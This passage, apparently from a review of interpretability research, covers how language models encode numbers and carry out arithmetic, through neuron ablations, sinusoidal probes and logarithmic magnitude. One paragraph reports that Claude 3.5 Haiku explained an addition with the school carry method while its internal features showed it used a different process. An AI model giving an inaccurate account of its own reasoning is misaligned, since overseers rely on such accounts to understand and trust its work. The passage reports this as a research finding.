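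They ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format and looked for those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, taking about 100 to 500 top-ranked neurons per layer in each format and keeping only those shared by all three preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention layers and earlier MLPs intact throughout, so the result applies only to the last part of the calculation.

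The researchers also took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. They conclude that the model uses the same mechanism in each format and fails when that mechanism is in the wrong state. But the successful run used the same numbers and had already reached the right answer, and the copied neurons are the ones that write that answer. The transfer may therefore supply a finished answer without repairing the calculation. Even so, it shows that the model writes answers in a compatible form in all three formats.

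Using the same matching test as Nikankin and colleagues, Naganna and colleagues found that 53.9 per cent of the addition neurons shared by all three formats in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same types of rule in each format, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The average across the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Partial matches were common because a neuron can have several labels. Still, many shared neurons appeared to follow partly different rules in different formats, so a label may describe a neuron's behaviour on one set of prompts better than its function.

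### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition, without starting from a prepared list of rules. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, which reproduces the layers' outputs using millions of features, with only a few hundred active at a time. The training text had no labels for numbers. The researchers afterwards worked out what the features meant, partly by plotting their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

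For 36 + 59, the active features formed two paths. One led from features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. The other led from features for the last digits 6 and 9 to a feature for that pair, and then to one for sums that end in 5. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The two paths closely resemble the approximation and classification that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. Neither path needs to carry a 1, because the rough sum already includes it.

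When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But its features showed that it had used the same two paths as before, so its explanation is poor evidence of its method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

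The model applies the narrow rule for adding 6 and 9 in very different contexts, including text that contains no explicit sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was active, for example, when the model had to predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

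These features give an imperfect picture of the model. The largest substitute had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and the researchers caution that its features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. A method that favours a few active features at a time could also represent a smooth circle as ten separate features, one for each last digit.

### Swapping one digit of the answer

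Baeumel and colleagues propose a more orderly arrangement, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. To find the units group, they sorted additions by the digits in the units column, so that 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both count as 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activation differs a lot between sums with different units columns, such as 7 + 1 and 2 + 3, but little between sums with the same one. They did the same for the tens and hundreds.

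In Llama 3 8B, the groups contain about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. To test the groups, the researchers copied one group's activations from a source sum into another sum and counted how often exactly the intended digit changed.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
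| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These are best-case results, because the researchers tried several cut-offs for the Fisher score and report the most successful one for each group. The swaps were also less clean than the 573 example suggests. When the researchers swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other mixtures of the two sums' digits gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to answers with at least one digit that belonged to neither sum in that position.

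Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large group for the hundreds, a short-lived one for the tens, which may check for a carry, and none for the units. The separate digit groups therefore depend on what a model has to produce next, rather than being a fixed feature of how models add.

All these sums avoided carrying, so Baeumel and colleagues ran a further test on Llama 3 8B. They started with 347 + 231 = 578 and copied in the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units column carries. The answer should become 582 if the group also held the carry, and 572 if it held only the digit. Digit-only answers gained the most probability, which suggests that the model handles carries elsewhere.

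This test also bears on the two-path method. If a model combined a rough size of 578 with a last digit of 2, it should output 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. The result seems to support separate digits, but it is an average over 200 pairs of sums, including some where both methods give the same answer. If the original sum were 576, for example, 572 would be closer than 582, so both methods would give 572. Separating the two kinds of case would make the test much more informative.

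### One neuron, two descriptions

A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 may be following a rule, but it could equally be responding to the sum's position on the circle of period 10, where sums ending in 5 are at 180°. The table compares a neuron that follows a strict rule with one whose activation follows the upper half of a wave.

| Last digit of the sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
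| Rule: "ends in 5" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper half of a wave of period 10 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |

The matching test cannot distinguish these neurons. The wave neuron would match the rule perfectly, because the prompts that activate it most are exactly the sums that end in 5. A neuron that followed a long wave would likewise match a rule that covers a range of numbers.

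One neuron in Llama 3 8B can be described by either a digit pattern or a periodic wave. The answers it promotes most strongly include 63, 163, 263, 364 and 464, and all of its top ten end in 63 or 64. Nikankin and colleagues classify it under digit patterns, as a neuron for results with a 6 in the tens place. A wave of period 100 that peaks between 63 and 64 would promote the same numbers. Nikankin and colleagues see periodic components as one part of a larger mechanism and suggest that some of the rules rely on them.

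A better test would check neighbouring digits. Removing neurons whose response is a wave peaking at 5 should also harm sums that end in 4 or 6, while removing neurons that follow a strict rule for 5 should not. The ablations compared prompts that fit a rule with all prompts that did not, so they did not test neighbouring digits separately. Even a neuron that responds to only one last digit could have periodic inputs, because several waves can add up to such a response.

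The way neurons work together would better distinguish the two accounts. If a model uses one method for all sums, rotating the first number by 36° on the circle of period 10 should raise the answer's last digit by one, whatever the second number is. If it uses a collection of rules, the same rotation might work for some pairs and fail for others. Another test is to compare 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which both end in 5. A Clock would compute both with the same formula, but if the model relies on a table of memorised pairs, an experimenter should be able to disrupt one sum without affecting the other.

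There is evidence for both accounts. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 looks like an entry in such a table, and some of its other features, such as those for sums that begin with 9, have sharp edges that a few waves cannot reproduce. In GPT-J, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron formulas all have the same form and preserved most of the model's performance. The two accounts are compatible if numbers arrive as periodic components that many specialised neurons then combine. They conflict only over whether those neurons carry out one formula or many separate ones.

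Baeumel and colleagues propose a similar compromise, in which the rule neurons are parts of their digit groups. Among the highest-scoring neurons, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. They describe the study as small and exploratory.

### When the last digit of the sum is missing

The Clock requires a model to represent each number on a circle and then combine the two circles. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found a model in which the circle for each number was readable but the circle for their sum was not. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on additions of numbers with up to 15 digits, then fitted linear probes to its hidden states on sums of two numbers below 1,000. The probes predicted the cosine and sine for each remainder.

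The table shows how often the probes correctly identified a last digit; guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. It also shows the result after a second kind of training, in which the researchers added periodic number features to the embeddings and rewarded the model for keeping numerical information in its hidden states.

| Training | Last digit of a | Last digit of b | Last digit of a + b |
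|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0% | 98.1% | 12.7% |
| With added number features | 99.6% | 99.8% | 84.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, probing correctly identified whether the sum was odd or even only 62.5 per cent of the time. Yet this model answered 94.4 per cent of additions correctly within its training range, so it must work out the last digit by the time it writes that digit. Tokenization may explain part of the gap, because Llama 3 writes sums of 1,000 or more, about half of those probed, as two tokens. The model can therefore start writing the answer before it has found the last digit.

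A model that had learned a general procedure should be able to add longer numbers. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent on numbers one or two digits longer than any in training. With the added features, it was 26.7 per cent on those numbers but fell to 0.1 per cent on numbers three or four digits longer. A readable last digit for the sum was therefore not enough to make the method general.

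Barman and colleagues state this conclusion narrowly because longer numbers test both the ability to represent numbers and the ability to add them. The probes covered only numbers below 1,000, so they cannot show which ability failed. Another of their experiments suggests that keeping track of the columns is part of the difficulty. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits, with explicit information about each digit's column but no help with carrying. Its accuracy on numbers of 23 and 24 digits was 34.2 per cent, compared with zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

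## Probes built from sine waves and how exactly they read numbers

Zhu and colleagues' linear probe read numbers imprecisely, which Kadlčík and colleagues attributed to the probe rather than the models. In a paper presented in November 2025, they showed that a probe built from sine waves identifies the exact number almost every time in all but one of the models they tested.

### How a probe can name a number it has never seen

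The researchers studied the embeddings of Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and the open research models OLMo 2, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it provides exactly 1,000 number vectors. That is too little data for an ordinary classifier, which learns separate weights for each possible answer. If the researchers hold out the only embedding of 347 for testing, the classifier has no example of 347 to learn from.

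Kadlčík and colleagues solved this with a fixed table that gives every number a code. In one version the code is a list of sines and cosines of the number at many frequencies. In another it is the number in binary, so 347 becomes 0101011011. The probe learns two matrices. W_in reduces the embedding x to 100 coordinates, and W_out converts the codes to the same 100 coordinates. Each number n with code c(n) then gets a score:

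score(n) = (W_out c(n)) · (W_in x)

The probe picks the number with the highest score. The code for 347 is in the table before fitting, so 347 gets a score even if its embedding wasn't used to fit the probe. If the embeddings contain a wave of period 10, the probe can learn from 7, 17 and 357 where on that wave a number ending in 7 should lie. Other waves, learned from other numbers, narrow the choice to 347.

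The researchers compared four probes:

| Probe | How it reads a number from the embedding x |
|---|---|
| Linear | w·x + b, rounded |
| Logarithmic | exp(w·x + b) − 1, rounded |
| Binary | The number whose binary code scores highest |
| Sinusoidal | The number whose sines and cosines score highest |

They split the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probes on each group after fitting them on the other 19. The binary and sinusoidal probes chose among all 1,000 numbers, so a random guess would be right one time in 1,000.

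As controls, they fitted the probes to random vectors and to the real embeddings in shuffled order, and accuracy was zero in both cases. W_in has 100 weights for each coordinate of the embedding, easily enough to memorise the numbers used for fitting, but the controls confirm that memorising does not help with new numbers. Because shuffling destroys every kind of order, these controls do not show that the order consists of waves. The comparison between the four probes is better evidence for that.

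### What the four probes found

The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate. In Llama 3.2 1B, it misread only four of the 1,000 numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. A linear probe rarely gives the exact integer if the embeddings encode size only roughly. A binary probe can read the last binary digit because the embeddings separate odd from even numbers, but the digit before it is a problem because it repeats every four numbers, and a period of 4 did not stand out in earlier studies.

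Number embeddings follow a pattern regular enough to predict where a missing number belongs. This finding is new, and it goes beyond the trivial fact that the embedding of 347 identifies 347 because no other token has the same vector.

Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts Zhu and colleagues' finding that models encode numbers linearly, but the conflict is narrower because the sinusoidal probe's scores are themselves linear functions of the embedding. The two teams also probed different representations. Zhu and colleagues used hidden states, while Kadlčík and colleagues used the embeddings of single tokens.

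### The exception: OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B. The main directions of variation in this model's embeddings show little of the wave pattern visible in the other models, and the Fourier transform of the embeddings has much more strength spread over the weak frequencies. Size alone does not explain this, since the embeddings of the larger Llama 3 70B have regular waves.

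Yet OLMo 2 32B is good at arithmetic. Kadlčík and colleagues tested eight models on adding numbers from 1 to 499 and on subtracting a smaller number from a larger one below 1,000, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% |
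| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.58% | 1.42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45% | 0.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

OLMo 2 32B lacks clear sine waves in its embeddings, yet it made fewer addition errors than any other model except Phi 4. A model can therefore add accurately without them. OLMo may still use waves later, because its early layers could turn 1,000 irregular vectors into a regular pattern before it starts to add. Probing its hidden states would test this. Kadlčík and colleagues say the OLMo exception calls into question how far Zhou and colleagues' conclusions generalise.

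### Repairing four embeddings

If irregular embeddings cause mistakes, a model's errors should often involve numbers that the probe misreads. The share of errors that did ranged from zero, for subtraction in Llama 3 8B, to 41 per cent, for addition in OLMo 2 13B. A high share means little by itself, because if a probe misread a fifth of all numbers, 36 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would contain at least one of them.

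Llama 3.2 1B allows a fairer comparison. Of its four misread numbers, only 4 could appear in the addition questions, and about 0.4 per cent of random pairs contain a 4. But 4.61 per cent of the model's addition errors involved a misread number, more than eleven times the share expected by chance. The link does not hold for subtraction, where 4, 977 and 999 could all appear. Only 0.39 per cent of subtraction errors involved a misread number, compared with 0.6 per cent expected by chance.

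Kadlčík and colleagues then tried to repair the four embeddings by adjusting each one until the probe, which they kept fixed, read it correctly. They did not train the model on any arithmetic. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions in which one of the four numbers was an input or the answer, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications.

This is causal evidence that the pattern affects the model's addition, although the researchers call the scale of the test anecdotal. About three-quarters of the addition errors remained. Two of the four numbers, 0 and 999, are at the ends of the range, where the probe learns from neighbours on only one side, so it may have misread them for reasons unrelated to the model.

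### A probe that learns its own frequencies

Largely the same team, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), extended the method from embeddings to hidden states in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*. They argued that models keep an accurate sinusoidal encoding through most of their layers. They revised the paper in April 2026 and published it that July as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*.

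The revised version introduced a probe that learns its frequencies instead of taking them from a fixed table. Each coordinate of a number's code is a wave with its own amplitude, frequency and phase:

coordinate k of the code for n = a_k × sin(f_k × n + φ_k)

During fitting, a penalty on the amplitudes pushes the probe to use only a few waves. This probe usually matched or outperformed the earlier one, especially at reading the results of calculations.

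The probe also worked with very little data. For the days of the week, the researchers fitted it to six days and tested it on the seventh. At its best layer, it placed six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months correctly in all six models. The earlier probe placed between three and seven days and between five and ten months correctly. Both probes were less accurate on the words from "one" to "ten".

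The new probe's only errors on days and months were Monday and January. When the researchers reversed the lists, it failed on Sunday and December instead. They suspect that the probe fails on whichever item is in position zero, which would make the errors a flaw in the probe rather than evidence about how models represent Monday or January.

### How far the models agree

To compare models, Štefánik and colleagues measured how similar each pair of number embeddings was within one model, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in another. Across eight models from the three families, these similarities always matched more closely for numbers than for randomly chosen tokens. The Phi models matched the others least.

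They also ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength and found that all the models had the same top 63. The agreement is perfect partly because they chose 63 as the largest number for which it held. It is still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 63 from about 500 possible frequencies would share only about eight. Shared frequencies do not guarantee equally readable embeddings, since Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in how often numbers occur in text.

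The word "universal" in the final title is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, so they did not retest OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

### From layer to layer

Within a model, the encoding changes little between the second layer and the second-to-last. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a probe to all layers but one and tested it on the one left out. The probe read 95 to 100 per cent of unseen numbers correctly in every intermediate layer of three models. Probes for the first and last layers did not transfer well to the others. The embeddings spread the number over many waves, while the intermediate layers of most models rely on a few.

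Štefánik and colleagues found that the number stayed readable in Llama 3.2 1B mainly because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The attention output largely broke the wave pattern, and the MLP that followed partly rebuilt it. A probe's high accuracy at layer 10 is therefore weak evidence that layer 10 does anything with the number.

### Numbers in recipes, dates and diagnoses

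Most experiments on number encoding use bare sums such as "347 + 231". Štefánik and colleagues also collected about 700,000 passages from recipes, legal documents, maths problems and lists of medical diagnosis codes. They replaced the numbers with random ones, because some numbers are much more common than others in ordinary text. They fitted a probe to each layer of six models and tested it on 100 numbers it had not seen. Accuracy was above 90 per cent in most cases and above 70 per cent in all but three. Most of the low scores came from the first and last layers.

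Probes fitted to prose worked about equally well on sums, but probes fitted to sums did much worse on prose. The prose probes detected something common to both settings, so the gap doesn't have to mean that models encode numbers differently in each. When every example has the same wording, a probe can rely on features of the hidden state that depend on that wording. The researchers recommend fitting probes to natural text and warn against drawing broad conclusions from synthetic prompts alone. This warning applies to most of the experiments on the magnitude direction, the digit circles and the helix.

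### Numbers that span several tokens

A Llama 3 model reads 123456789 as three tokens, 123, 456 and 789. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover the earlier tokens from the hidden state at the last one. The probe identified the token just before the last with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

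The tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, gave very different results. It recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, and even then with only 50 per cent accuracy, but could sometimes recover other words from five positions back. These results alone would suggest that models keep less information about earlier numbers than about earlier words.

Even if a probe can read the tokens 123, 456 and 789 at one position, the model may be storing them separately rather than combining them into a single value. Mistral 7B seems to keep the digits of 5678 separate in a similar way when it adds.

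### Finding the right answer inside a wrong one

Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes to read the result of a calculation before the model wrote it. In Llama 3.2 3B, they counted how often the model answered incorrectly when a probe on at least one layer had found the correct result, and how often it answered correctly when no probe had.

| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
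| Model's accuracy | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Probe found the result, model answered wrongly | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Probe missed the result, model answered correctly | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

The researchers conclude that later layers often overwrite a correct result. A success at any layer counted, so the probes had many attempts at each question. The last row also shows that the probes miss information the model has, because no probe found the answer in about a quarter of the multiplications the model got right.

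As a crude fix, they deleted, one at a time, the three layers where correct results most often disappeared. For division, each deletion reduced errors by 27 to 64 per cent. For multiplication, only one deletion helped, raising accuracy from 90.4 to 92.9 per cent.

A further experiment tested whether the model responds to what the probe reads. For each number, the researchers adjusted a random vector until the probe read it as that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed the vector for the correct answer into its hidden state. With the best layer and mixing ratio, this corrected up to 30 per cent of errors in multiplication and up to 42 per cent in division. The method can't fix errors in practice, because the experimenter must already know the answer. But the only information the vectors contained about the answer was what the probe responds to, so the model must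 respond to some of the same directions.

Zhou and colleagues relied on the logit lens to claim that a model refines its answer gradually. Štefánik and colleagues could read sums fairly accurately in earlier layers with their probes, and they take this as evidence against the claim. However, they report in their appendix that the probe's average error shrinks from layer to layer, which fits gradual refinement quite well.

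### Building the waves in

The researchers who had found periodic components in GPT-2-XL later designed an encoding based on them. *FoNE*, presented at ICLR 2026, replaces each number in a text with a single number token and adds cosine-sine pairs with periods 10, 100, 1000 and so on to its embedding. Each digit takes up two coordinates, and digits after the decimal point get shorter periods. For 4.17, the pairs have periods 10, 1 and 0.1 and give the remainders 4.17, 0.17 and 0.07.

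The method encodes input and output numbers slightly differently. For each digit of the answer, it compares two coordinates of the last hidden state with the ten points of a digit circle and picks the closest. In the input for 347, the smooth wave of period 100 is at 169.2°, which is closer to the point for 5 (180°) than to the point for the correct tens digit, 4 (144°). If the model passed its input straight to the output, the answer would be 357. The model therefore has to learn to convert smooth waves into digit circles.

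The researchers trained small models from scratch on one type of arithmetic at a time. For adding six-digit decimals, a model with 38 million parameters reached 99 per cent accuracy after 6,400 training examples. Models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. The small model also outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. It was the only model to answer every one of more than 100,000 test questions correctly.

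Part of the gain may come from using a single token per number, since the model does not have to assemble and align the digits. But a single token is not enough. xVal, an earlier method included in the comparison, also uses one token, but it represents the number only by scaling a vector in proportion to the number's size. Like a magnitude direction, this is too imprecise for exact sums.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that the periodic design simplifies addition but not multiplication. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles. To multiply 347 by 12, it has to multiply the angle for 347 by 12, which requires 12 as a quantity, not as another angle. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network must decode the numbers, multiply them and encode the result again.

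In Kreitner and colleagues' experiments, small models with the periodic encoding learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. This is compatible with the perfect multiplication scores in *FoNE*, because those models were trained on one task with numbers of up to four digits, while Kreitner and colleagues used up to 15 significant digits and trained each model on several tasks at once. Models using their own encoding, which supplies the 64 binary digits that a computer uses to store a number, were nearly perfect on comparison and all four basic operations.

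The binary code was worse for reading pre-trained embeddings but better for building a calculator into a model. The encoding a model learns from text is therefore not necessarily the best one for arithmetic, and the success of a hand-built encoding is not evidence that ordinary models use it.

### What a sine-shaped probe can miss

A probe designed around the expected encoding needs less data to find it, so Kadlčík and colleagues could work with one example per number. But a sinusoidal probe's success does not establish the encoding's exact shape, because the probe can mix waves of many periods to fit a digit circle or a gently curved line as well as a smooth wave.

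A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. The low score on OLMo 2 32B could mean that its embeddings encode numbers in a regular pattern other than sine waves, that they contain sine waves obscured by noise, or that they have no regular pattern at all.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied how numbers are encoded without assuming a shape. They tested Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that reads text and images, on additions and subtractions with numbers below 100. They started with 22 arbitrary directions in the hidden state and adjusted them until copying the coordinates along those directions from one problem to another transferred the answer. When they copied coordinates along the final directions, the model wrote the full answer to the source problem in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was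 text or an image.

They then kept only the 11 directions that looked most like sine waves. In Gemma 4, these recovered 23 per cent of the effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, so looking only for waves in Gemma 4 would have missed most of what controls its answers.

Some of the difference may come from how the two models write numbers. Gemma 4 produces one digit at a time, and its output layer uses 9 of the 22 directions to choose the next digit. The other 13 hold information for later digits. When two answers began with the same digit, swapping their coordinates along these 13 directions left that digit unchanged but switched the following digit to the other answer's in 77.6 per cent of cases. Llama 3.1 writes all three digits as one token, so its output directions have to distinguish a thousand numbers whose embeddings are periodic. A similar search in OLMo 2 32B, which also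 has a token for every number up to 999, would be a cleaner test of whether a model can add without waves.

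## Evidence that magnitude is encoded on a logarithmic scale

A model can encode a number's size as well as its periodic features. Rough size is enough for some tasks, such as judging whether 347 guests will fit in a hall for 200. Several studies have measured how hidden states arrange numbers by size, and they mostly point to a logarithmic scale, on which 100 is as far from 200 as 1 is from 2.

### Order and spacing along a fitted line

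In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on numbers clustered around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each number x came at the end of a prompt with three solved examples, in the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=". They saved the hidden state at the final equals sign, keeping only the numbers that the model copied correctly. They projected these states onto their first principal component, the direction of greatest variation. This method doesn't use the numbers' values, so it can't force them into order.

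A rank correlation measures order and is 1 if the numbers lie on the line in perfect order. An index, β, measures how fast the gaps between neighbouring clusters grow. If position were proportional to value, each gap would be ten times the one before, so β would be 10. On a logarithmic scale, all the gaps are equal and β is 1. The control used random strings of letters, which have no numerical value, matched to the numbers in length.

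| Model | Order, numbers | Order, letters | β, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 |

Every β is much closer to 1 than to 10, but the value for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers are barely in order.

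In Mistral 7B and Pythia, the letter strings were almost as well ordered as the numbers, so length alone can produce much of the effect. A line that encoded only how many digits a number has would also give a β of about 1, because the average number of digits rises by one from each cluster to the next. If the numbers were spread evenly over four lengths, its rank correlation would be √(1 − 1/4²), or about 0.97. But the line accounted for more of the variation for numbers (31 to 60 per cent) than for letters (16 to 24 per cent), so the hidden states probably encode more than length.

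The result also depends on how researchers choose the line. When AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for the line that best predicted the numbers' values, β ranged from 1.15 in GPT-2 Large to 14.87 in Mistral 7B. They argue that this method distorts the spacing to match those values.

### Distances between hidden states

Researchers can avoid choosing a line by measuring the distances between hidden states. Cacioli (2026) did this for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. Weber's law, from the study of human perception, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are judging. A logarithmic scale would produce this behaviour.

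Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences. For each layer, Cacioli then used all 325 pairs of numbers to test whether the distance between two hidden states was better predicted by the difference between the numbers or by the difference between their logarithms.

The logarithm fit the distances better than the plain difference in all 16 layers tested in each model, which make up the later half of the network. At the best layers of Llama 3 8B, it explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in the distances, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for the plain difference. The version of Llama without instruction training had almost the same pattern, so the pattern comes from pre-training. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, the logarithm was also the better fit in every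 layer tested, but the fit was looser than in Llama.

Cacioli also separated the effect of a number's size from that of its digit count. Log-magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for digit count. This is better evidence for magnitude than the fitted lines, since digit count alone can't separate 2 from 8. Digit count still has some effect. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up on six models, the fit improved when the formula added an extra gap wherever the number of digits changes, as between 9 and 10.

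The distances don't single out a logarithm, as Cacioli acknowledges, because any smooth scale that compresses large numbers would give similar results.

Zhu and colleagues' probe also predicted a logarithm, so their result doesn't conflict with Cacioli's, although Cacioli writes that they found the opposite, a linear scale.

### What the 26 numbers could not reveal

Cacioli's test numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Every number above 9 is a multiple of ten, except for the number 15. A wave of period 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at every multiple of ten, so such waves would be almost invisible across those 17 numbers.

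In 120 of the 325 pairs, both numbers are multiples of ten, and the short waves add nothing to the distance between them. In another 144 pairs, one number is a single digit and the other is a multiple of ten. In these pairs, the short waves add the same amount to the distance between 3 and 10 as to the distance between 3 and 700. Only the remaining 61 pairs, which consist of two single digits or include 15, could show more of the short waves' effect. Even the wave of period 100 has the same value at 100, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000.

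Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the size-based formulas fitted poorly. They never did, so the check was not run. But a good fit doesn't rule out periodic patterns, even with better test numbers, because distances mostly reflect whatever varies most. If a hidden state contained only a number's base-2 logarithm, on one coordinate, and a circle of radius 0.5 for the units digit, the logarithm would account for most of the distance between numbers of very different sizes.

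| Pair | Distance from the logarithm | Distance from the circle | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 347 | 6.85 | 0.95 | 6.92 |
| 347 and 348 | 0.004 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

For 3 and 347, the circle adds only 1 per cent to the distance, so the encoding would look almost purely logarithmic over a wide range of numbers. But the circle separates 347 from 348, and a later layer could read it easily by giving the circle's two coordinates large weights. The distances therefore show that size accounts for much of the variation between numbers, but they don't show that size matters most for arithmetic. Repeating the test on every integer from 300 to 399 would make the waves much easier to see, because the logarithm changes little over that range.

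### Editing the magnitude direction

Cacioli tested whether the models use magnitude by fitting a probe to its logarithm and shifting hidden states along the probe's direction while the models compared two quantities. The planned version of this test used numbers written in digits. Both models answered more than 97 per cent of these questions correctly without the edit, and the edit did not meet the success criterion set in advance.

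Cacioli then tried harder questions, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. The table compares the effect of the edit with the effect of shifting the hidden state in a random direction.

| Model and layer | Effect relative to a random direction |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 4.07 times |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 13 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 22 | 2.29 times |

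In Llama, the edit had a clear but small effect at layer 5, an early layer where the logarithmic pattern was weak. It changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points. The edit had almost no effect at layer 23, where the pattern was strongest. The two layers differed much less in Mistral, so the evidence for this contrast comes mainly from Llama.

Cacioli suggests that the early layers use magnitude for the comparison, while the later ones may keep it for other predictions. A simpler possibility is that the edit at layer 23 came after the model had already compared the numbers. The direction is also uncertain, because the probe had 4,096 weights but only 26 numbers to fit, so many directions would have fitted perfectly.

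Heinzerling and Inui (2024) had found larger effects in earlier work on facts, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama 2 models for properties such as people's birth years and cities' populations. They found directions in the hidden states at the entity's name that predicted the models' answers, then shifted the hidden states along those directions.

Llama 2 13B correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. As the researchers pushed further along one direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Across 100 people, the correlation between the size of the push and the year was 0.84. The prompt doesn't include the birth year, so the edit changes a quantity the model recalled rather than copied.

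The model's answers changed in jumps, with plateaus in between. For the German town of Zittau, its population figure rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion with a moderate push in one direction, but fell only to 12,000 with the strongest push in the other. These changes fit neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may be more likely to output figures that are common in text, such as the population of China.

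The edits also affected other properties. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed people's death years too, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui think this model may have a general direction from small to large, which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question.

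### Magnitude alongside parity and digits

A hidden state can encode a number's magnitude alongside other information about that number. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, it found one direction for magnitude and another for parity (whether a number is odd or even), at an angle of 88.8° to each other. Parity repeats with period 2, so magnitude and a periodic feature can coexist with little interference.

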